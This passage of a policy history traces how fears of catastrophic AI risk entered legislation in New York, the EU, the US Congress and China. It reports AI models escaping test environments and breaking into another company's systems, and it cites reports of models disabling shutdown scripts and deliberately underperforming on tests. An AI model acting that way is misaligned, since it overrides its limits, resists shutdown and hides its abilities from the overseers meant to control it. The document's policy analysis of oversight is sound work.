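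Experiments on individuals also cannot show how institutions such as ministries and foundations set agendas or distribute money and expertise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work.

In New York there was little reason for bills on catastrophic risk to crowd out bills on existing harms. Bores said that the state passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27. He had separate bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and said that most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with harms that already existed. New York's legislature passes enough laws to deal with both kinds of danger, but Congress may have to choose between them, so the charge of crowding out is more plausible there.

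The best evidence that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms comes from Europe. The EU's code of practice made discrimination an optional risk for companies to consider but kept loss of control compulsory, and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but not its duties on systemic risk. This does not prove that concern about catastrophe weakened the other protections, because companies had their own reasons for wanting the high-risk rules delayed. But someone harmed by a biased hiring system in 2026 had less protection than the original timetable promised.

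### Rules that large firms can afford

Compliance has fixed costs, so it weighs less on bigger companies. If a safety team and its reports cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. This part of the charge is sound economics, but it does not apply to most start-ups in New York, because the law's main duties begin only above $500 million in revenue. Hochul's rewrite made the law less useful for keeping out new competitors, because the June bill would have covered a company that spent heavily on training and earned nothing. Transformer thought Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence might be such a company.

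The laws that passed are nevertheless ones that large companies can accept. California did not enact SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its compulsory audits, and Bores's outside review was dropped from the New York bill before the vote. Critics are right about this outcome, but the warnings justified stricter rules. If a model could help to kill a hundred people, the obvious rule is to prohibit its release until it is safe. New York's legislators voted for that rule by large majorities, but the governor's negotiated rewrite removed it.

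## The US Congress: from hearings to competing bills, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but Congress had not. Senators had questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023, four months before Scott Wiener published his first outline bill in California.

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, require tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and bring in independent auditors. Shevlane, Anderljung and their colleagues, including OpenAI staff, made similar proposals in papers published over the next two months. A company head therefore took the ideas to Congress before the researchers published them.

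The fear behind the proposals came across less well. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied by talking about jobs.

In July the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing system run by an independent body. That autumn Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and critics, including one forum on "doomsday scenarios". The resulting roadmap of May 2024 left it to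 the Senate's committees to write laws.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which required a test instead of a licence. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The drafters used more of the researchers' vocabulary than California's drafters had. They defined "loss-of-control scenario" and also "scheming behavior", which means that a system deceives its operators about its abilities or aims. Joseph Carlsmith, whose earlier report Anderljung and colleagues had drawn on, published a long study of "scheming" in 2023. But AI companies were also using the word by 2025, so its presence in the bill does not show that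 the drafters had read Carlsmith.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Donald Trump's administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies, and many of those companies wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state laws. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House kept trying, issuing an executive order on a national policy framework in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

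In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were soon negotiating a compromise bill that would put federal duties on frontier developers and suspend some state laws.

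The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published on 4 June, would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the obvious targets. The draft also covered subjects that had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as disclosures about mass layoffs caused by AI.

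People on both sides disliked the bargain. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written". Whether he was right depends on how much the state laws achieve. SB 53 has no inspectors and small penalties, so giving it up for compulsory outside assessment might have been a good trade. But a state can strengthen its law next year, and the draft would have prevented that for three years.

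### The FRONTIER Act and its Californian model

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

Much of the text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from SB 53. The act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same structure and numbers as SB 53's, and many of the same phrases.

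| Element | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The same |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help "that is not publicly available" with those weapons or cyber weapons |
| Crimes | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | The same |
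| Control | Evading the control of the developer or user | The same |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | The same, but officials may raise the threshold |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incidents to report | Mostly those that cause actual harm | Also theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, without harm |
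| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The FRONTIER Act's drafters moved closer to California's SB 53 as they revised their bill. The July bill includes SB 53's condition that the harm come from a single incident, which the Future of Privacy Forum found missing from the June draft. The drafters also copied SB 53's phrase about evading control, which probably came from Anderljung and colleagues' paper by way of Biden's executive order. They also drew on New York's RAISE Act, which has the same 72-hour deadline and the same duties to register, name the company's main owners and pay fees.

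The change to the weapons clause could matter because expert-level help may consist of patient guidance through facts that anyone can find in a library. Such guidance is one way a model could make an untrained person dangerous. A court would have to decide whether the guidance was "publicly available" because the facts were. But the new wording also covers a small piece of secret information that falls short of expert help.

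Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under-secretary for AI security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it over time. The drafters told the under-secretary to consider advances in algorithms, but only when deciding whether to cover fewer models.

Under the FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident, OpenAI would probably have had to report that month's break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours as a loss of control, though the bill does not define "loss of control". Under SB 53, it might not have had to report the break-in at all. One of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited a break-out from a testing environment "just this week", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The break-out cannot have inspired the bill as a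 whole, because the June draft already contained most of its main ideas.

In the same announcement, the sponsors still promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

### Licensed verifiers

The bill's strictest duties would fall on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the under-secretary. The process would work like this:

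1. An organisation applies for a licence by submitting its proposed tests and methods and showing that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Once hired, it examines the developer's safety framework, records, staff and systems. This includes models that the company uses only internally.
3. At least every six months, it reports its findings to the developer and the under-secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
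4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The drafters define this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The simplest reading is that a model passes if

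B > p × L,

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes as long as p is below

$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.05,

or 5 per cent. Regulators of nuclear power stations insist on far smaller probabilities than that. Unlike the EU, which leaves acceptable levels of risk to each company, the FRONTIER Act's drafters did set a standard, but it is a permissive one, and it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

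The bill's provisions for acting on a bad report are also weak. They would penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier, withholding records or misleading officials, but not for falling below the standard. The under-secretary would, however, have to write rules on when corrections are compulsory.

The idea of private regulators is older than the bill. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI themselves. Under their proposal, governments would decide what results they wanted, licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them, and AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators.

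Fathom, a non-profit, promoted a version of this in California, where it backed a 2025 bill, SB 813. That bill would have let developers choose to be certified in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal immunity to the verifiers. Several of SB 813's grounds for revoking a licence reappear in the federal text, including a misleading plan, lost independence and outdated methods. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, welcomed the federal bill and said that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work.

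The idea probably reached Congress by this route, given the similar design, the shared wording and Fathom's public support. But the sponsors did not name Fathom as a drafter in their statements. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, thanked only "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates."

The main practical objection is that developers would have hardly any verifiers to hire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a private market for it does not yet exist, and hand it over gradually if one develops. The bill's drafters seem to have foreseen the problem. Developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the under-secretary licensed one with room for clients, and a congressional watchdog would report on the market every year. But if no suitable organisation applied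 for a licence, developers would never be required to hire a verifier.

A verifier that depends on a few rich clients may also hesitate to criticise them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and would let officials revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved unsafe. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, even though the threat of being sued helps keep financial auditors careful.

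### The power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to give written reasons for the order and state the conditions for lifting it. The order would take effect once served on the developer and, by default, would also cover any model made by modifying the original.

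SB 53 contains no such power, and neither did Biden's order. The power comes closest to the enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, but it applies only in emergencies. The threshold is lower than it sounds, because the drafters define an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm. Read literally, the definition can be met before a disaster is close. A company would contest that reading in court.

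On the same day, Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a simpler bill. It would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the proposal to the break-in, but the idea is older, since SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

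### September 2026

By September the conditions for a law looked unusually good. Three leading companies had admitted to escapes by their models. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and there were further calls for a slowdown.

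The warnings reached at least some senators directly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the California Democrat Adam Schiff wrote on 13 September that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He was not sure that everyone in Congress had done the same. His experience may not be typical, because a senator from California is more likely than most to meet people from AI companies.

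Three days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Senators were discussing a duty of care for developers, an idea that Wiener had given up in California after the veto of SB 1047. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Hawley had a safety bill, and the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy was about to bring a kill-switch bill to the Senate floor. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, none of these three proposals had a vote scheduled.

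Kennedy's switch differed from Lieu's in that companies, rather than the government, would control it. Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no member objects. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he chose this route because he thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections in November and unlikely in the weeks after them.

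In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The main Senate talks were between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz also objected to a bill from another Democrat, Mark Warner. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz blamed the lack of "bipartisan agreement on that bill" and said the committee could not consider it before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies.

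### Why alarm did not become law

The simplest explanation is that a third of the Senate and the whole House were up for election within weeks, and members wanted to be at home campaigning. But the election does not explain why the House passed nothing in the summer, when it had a bipartisan bill and the news of the break-in was fresh. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan held a leadership post on their committee, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out, so they could not decide when their bill would come to a vote.

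Members also agreed that something was wrong, but not on what to do. The proposals included private verifiers, government testers, a duty of care, a switch controlled by companies, a switch controlled by officials, and a ban. Several could have gone into the same law, but some reflected opposite views of whether the government or the companies should be in charge. Preemption of state laws made agreement harder still, because many Republicans saw it as the reason to accept a federal law at all, while many safety advocates thought it could make a federal law worse than none.

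Trump's position removed much of the remaining pressure to legislate. He called the idea of an AI takeover "a Hoax" on 14 September, so he was unlikely to press Republicans in Congress for a law to prevent one. The accord then gave them a reason to wait, because companies had promised to do some of what a law would require. The NIH guidelines had probably given Congress a similar reason to wait in the 1970s.

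September 2026 is a hard case for John Kingdon's theory. There was a vivid problem, a finished bill and several determined sponsors, yet nothing passed. A defender can reply that a policy window also needs political will, and that this was missing. That defence could excuse any failure, because someone can always say afterwards that the will was not there. It is somewhat more credible here because Kennedy predicted the failure two weeks before the talks broke down. The theory can still be defended, but it did not help much in telling a real opportunity from an apparent one.

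Paul Sabatier's theory does better, because the two sides had fought over preemption for more than a year and neither gave up its position under the pressure of the break-ins. Peter Haas's theory does not easily explain the timing. Experts had rarely been so vocal or had such good access, and officials had rarely been so uncertain, but these conditions produced bills and statements instead of a law.

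### Bills written by companies

In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for regulating frontier models, which would require models to be assessed before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three weak points in the plan. First, the requirement would depend on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Second, the plan assumes that a new industry of private assessors will appear, although there are only about five frontier laboratories and a government team might check them faster and more independently. Third, OpenAI accepted liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but only as a general principle, while the institute regards liability as the part that would give the other duties consequences.

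In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence. The blueprint still proposes a check before release but leaves much of it to private firms.

Anthropic's proposal caused more anger. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

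- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.
- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, but not on condition of a favourable result.
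- Evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- The law would preempt some state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft takes its numbers from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose. In the draft they also limit when the government may act, which sets a high bar for an emergency order. The draft lists fewer dangers than SB 53, and its published summary doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

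Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. This is plausible, even though the bill creates a power to block models. The administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to one model without such a statute, and a law that listed the only permissible grounds for blocking a model could rule out similar action in future. Anthropic therefore had a direct commercial interest in the clause setting out those grounds, whatever its other motives.

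Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been openly promoting since June. Its defenders could add that a precise test has some value, because a government with unlimited power to block models might use that power against companies it disliked. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The groups that objected were often Anthropic's allies in state politics, so it is hard to treat the company and the safety movement as a single interest.

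### The bills on the table in December

Three detailed proposals were before Congress in early December. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not put his name to the new version.

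Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Licence required for each advanced model | No general licence |
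| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Enforced through the licence | None |
| Limits on AI-run research | CAISI could set limits on growth in capabilities and require human oversight | No comparable power | No comparable power |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
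| Sponsors | Both parties | Democrat | Democrat |

A licence gives the strongest control in principle, because a company cannot release a model until officials approve it. Its value depends on how well those officials understand the model. SAFE AI's sponsors would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test a model before its developer used it, even internally. This addresses a weakness of licensing, since a model can escape or help build its successor long before anyone applies to release it. However, CAISI would need to recruit many people, and the companies can pay them far more.

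SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Depending on the clause's final wording, such a rule might have let Hugging Face recover its losses from OpenAI without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

SAFE AI's most unusual provision concerns research done by AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom made this idea central to *Superintelligence*, and the EU's code of practice mentions automated AI research as a source of loss of control. SAFE AI goes further and, according to Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development, and keep people meaningfully involved. In effect,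 officials could forbid fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues call this power "pacing", which recalls *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. The shared word only suggests that the statement influenced SAFE AI, but the link to another bill is clear. The office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would do less than the employees had asked for. They wanted tools to control the speed of research, and the bill would tell CAISI to monitor how far AI systems were doing that research on their own.

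The influences on the three larger proposals are harder to identify. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still working with the relevant committees and taking advice from "experts and safety leaders", but he named no organisation. He cited recent incidents and expert warnings as reasons to hurry. Schiff had written in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions, and gave the companies credit for asking for regulation. The MONITOR Act's title fits his interest in monitors. Its verifiers, like those in the revised FRONTIER Act, follow the model that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019.

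None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so the position appeals to some Republicans who care about states' rights and to Democrats who want stricter rules. California and New York also have laws in force or about to take effect, and a member from either state who voted to cancel them would have to explain why.

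Another, less encouraging reason may be that the sponsors who dropped preemption don't expect a bill to pass soon, so they have little need to make concessions. Preemption was the main thing that industry and many Republicans stood to gain from the June draft, and these sponsors have so far attracted one Republican between them.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. She has already published principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats will therefore have to offer Republicans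 something, and preemption is the obvious thing for Republicans to ask for. Even if SAFE AI became law as written, most of its measures would not apply for another 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

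## China: scientific advice inside a one-party system

People who want Congress to act on AI can publish a draft bill, brief a senator or pay for advertisements. China has no competitive elections and no open lobbying of that kind, so people there who fear an AI catastrophe depend largely on state-controlled advisory posts to influence policy. Several of them hold such posts, and their concerns now appear in official guidance and in the Communist Party's main journal of theory, but hardly at all in binding law.

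Official wording is also harder to interpret in China than in Brussels or Sacramento. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of AI escaping human control, hackers or forbidden political content.

### The advisers

Chinese ministries fill their advisory bodies mainly with academics. Sheehan thinks this gives senior scientists more influence over policy than their peers have in the United States, and company heads less.

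Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and had led a study session on AI for the party's Politburo, took up the loss-of-control argument early. In a 2021 paper, he and his colleagues considered an intelligence explosion and wrote that, without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". This resembles "Is the default outcome doom?", the title of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

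Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, began to mention catastrophic risks from AI around 2020. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that AI could lead to human extinction and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

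Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval, seeking power and helping build weapons of mass destruction. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to accept the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit.

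In February 2025 Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also lists Zeng Yi, another scientist worried about superhuman AI, among its leaders. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the British institute, but it is a network of existing institutions that mostly represents China abroad, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. It does not test models itself.

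Some of its members test models, including the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Singer and colleagues, the members' tests range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether its answers harm China's image. At a conference in July 2024, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, joined Yao in calling for more safety research. Gao said at the same conference that human-level AI was a distant possibility, so the scientists who had raised the alarm disagreed about how urgent the risk was.

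Independent groups have a smaller role. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, promotes good safety practice and explains Chinese views to foreigners. Its head, Brian Tse, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers cared less about an intelligence explosion than about useful applications. That may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

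### A phrase on its way up

For years, party leaders had said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control the technology, rather than that people should control the machines. In its ethical norms of September 2021, Xue's committee instead called for AI to remain "always under human control". President Xi Jinping used nearly the same words two years later in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for other countries.

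The committee had an official channel to the government, and the wording changed before Xi adopted it. This is reasonable evidence that the scientists supplied the wording, though the phrase is general enough that Xi's staff could have found it elsewhere.

Xi used the phrase again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Official guidance had already used those two categories, which suggests that technical vocabulary had reached his speechwriters. But Chinese cybersecurity specialists use both terms widely, so the speechwriters may have taken them from elsewhere.

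After July the phrase loses most of its value as evidence of scientists' influence, because officials repeat what Xi says whether or not a scientist has persuaded them. The same sentence about monitoring, early warning and human control appears almost word for word in official guidance from September and a party essay from November.

### Three versions of a framework

The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee known as TC260 publishes under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI. The first version came out on 9 September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is the committee's own English text. It raises the possibility that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. Two of these, self-replication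 and power-seeking, had been among the Beijing red lines six months earlier. Western papers had listed them too, so the drafters may have read those instead. Self-awareness probably came from somewhere else, since Bostrom's argument does not require a conscious machine.

The second version, of September 2025, was more practical. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models absorb dangerous knowledge in training. The drafters worried that terrorists could use AI to retrieve this knowledge, and wanted developers to exclude sensitive material from training data. To guard against loss of control, they proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that there be "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.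 Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an accompanying explanation that the revision had brought existential risks into policy.

It also covered nearly thirty risks, including unemployment, political content and dependence on chatbots. The drafters offered little more than better assessment of security flaws to address the danger that criminals might adapt openly published models. Chinese companies publish many such models, and the government has generally supported them.

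The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes closest to the researchers' argument. It says that a model may break rules and take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation *in order to complete its task*. This is Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which the EU's Recital 110 lacks. The framework also cites unnamed industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly in tests to hide their abilities, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The test-environment case closely resembles what OpenAI had disclosed in July, so foreign companies' disclosures probably influenced the text.

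They now mention "catastrophic risks", want to study common international rules for them, and ask whether self-improving AI will escape human control. But they also call innovation the "first priority" and list foreign export controls on chips among the safety risks. Export controls fit on that list because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", though a Western reader would call them a trade dispute.

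### What the law requires

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in Huaqiaowang's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the latest one a ruler that regulators can check a company against. A Chinese company that depends on the regulator's goodwill may find it unwise to ignore such guidance, but outsiders cannot measure that pressure.

| Text | Legal force | Catastrophic risk |
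|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration rules on algorithms and deepfakes, from 2022 | Binding | Not their purpose; companies must assess mainly content and social risks |
| Decision of the party's Third Plenum, July 2024 | Party policy, which the state is expected to carry out | Calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control and misuse for weapons |
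| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Binding | General commitment to monitor and assess AI risks |
| National AI law | Not yet published | Unknown |

The sentence on AI in the Third Plenum decision is vague, but party leaders placed it beside others on disasters, drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that they had large threats to public safety in mind, though an official explanation published afterwards mentioned jobs and privacy instead.

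The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a legal basis for further rules, but it sets no test or threshold for developers and does not mention weapons or loss of control.

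Technical standards could turn the guidance into duties. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement the first framework, and ten days after the second version appeared it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States. However, the first standards to take effect included those on labelling AI-generated content, which serve the party's older concern with information.

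China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to the news site ifeng, companies would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes" would make compliance easier. Wang gave no date for a bill and, in the remarks that the two outlets report, did not mention loss of control, although ifeng itself presented the plan as an answer to the summer's break-ins.

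Legal scholars have tried to supply the text for a future AI law. Teams led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law published model laws in 2023 and 2024, and Zhejiang University's version followed in October 2026. These drafts are the nearest Chinese equivalent to the bills that American campaign groups write, but no legislator can introduce them over the leadership's objection.

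### The essay in *Qiushi*

The strongest warning appeared in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

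Those are the main steps of Bostrom's 2014 argument. The journal's term, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous, because some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the reference to diverging goals makes the technical meaning more likely.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Editors of a Central Committee journal are unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that the leadership considers absurd. Qiushi's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors did not treat it as a mistake.

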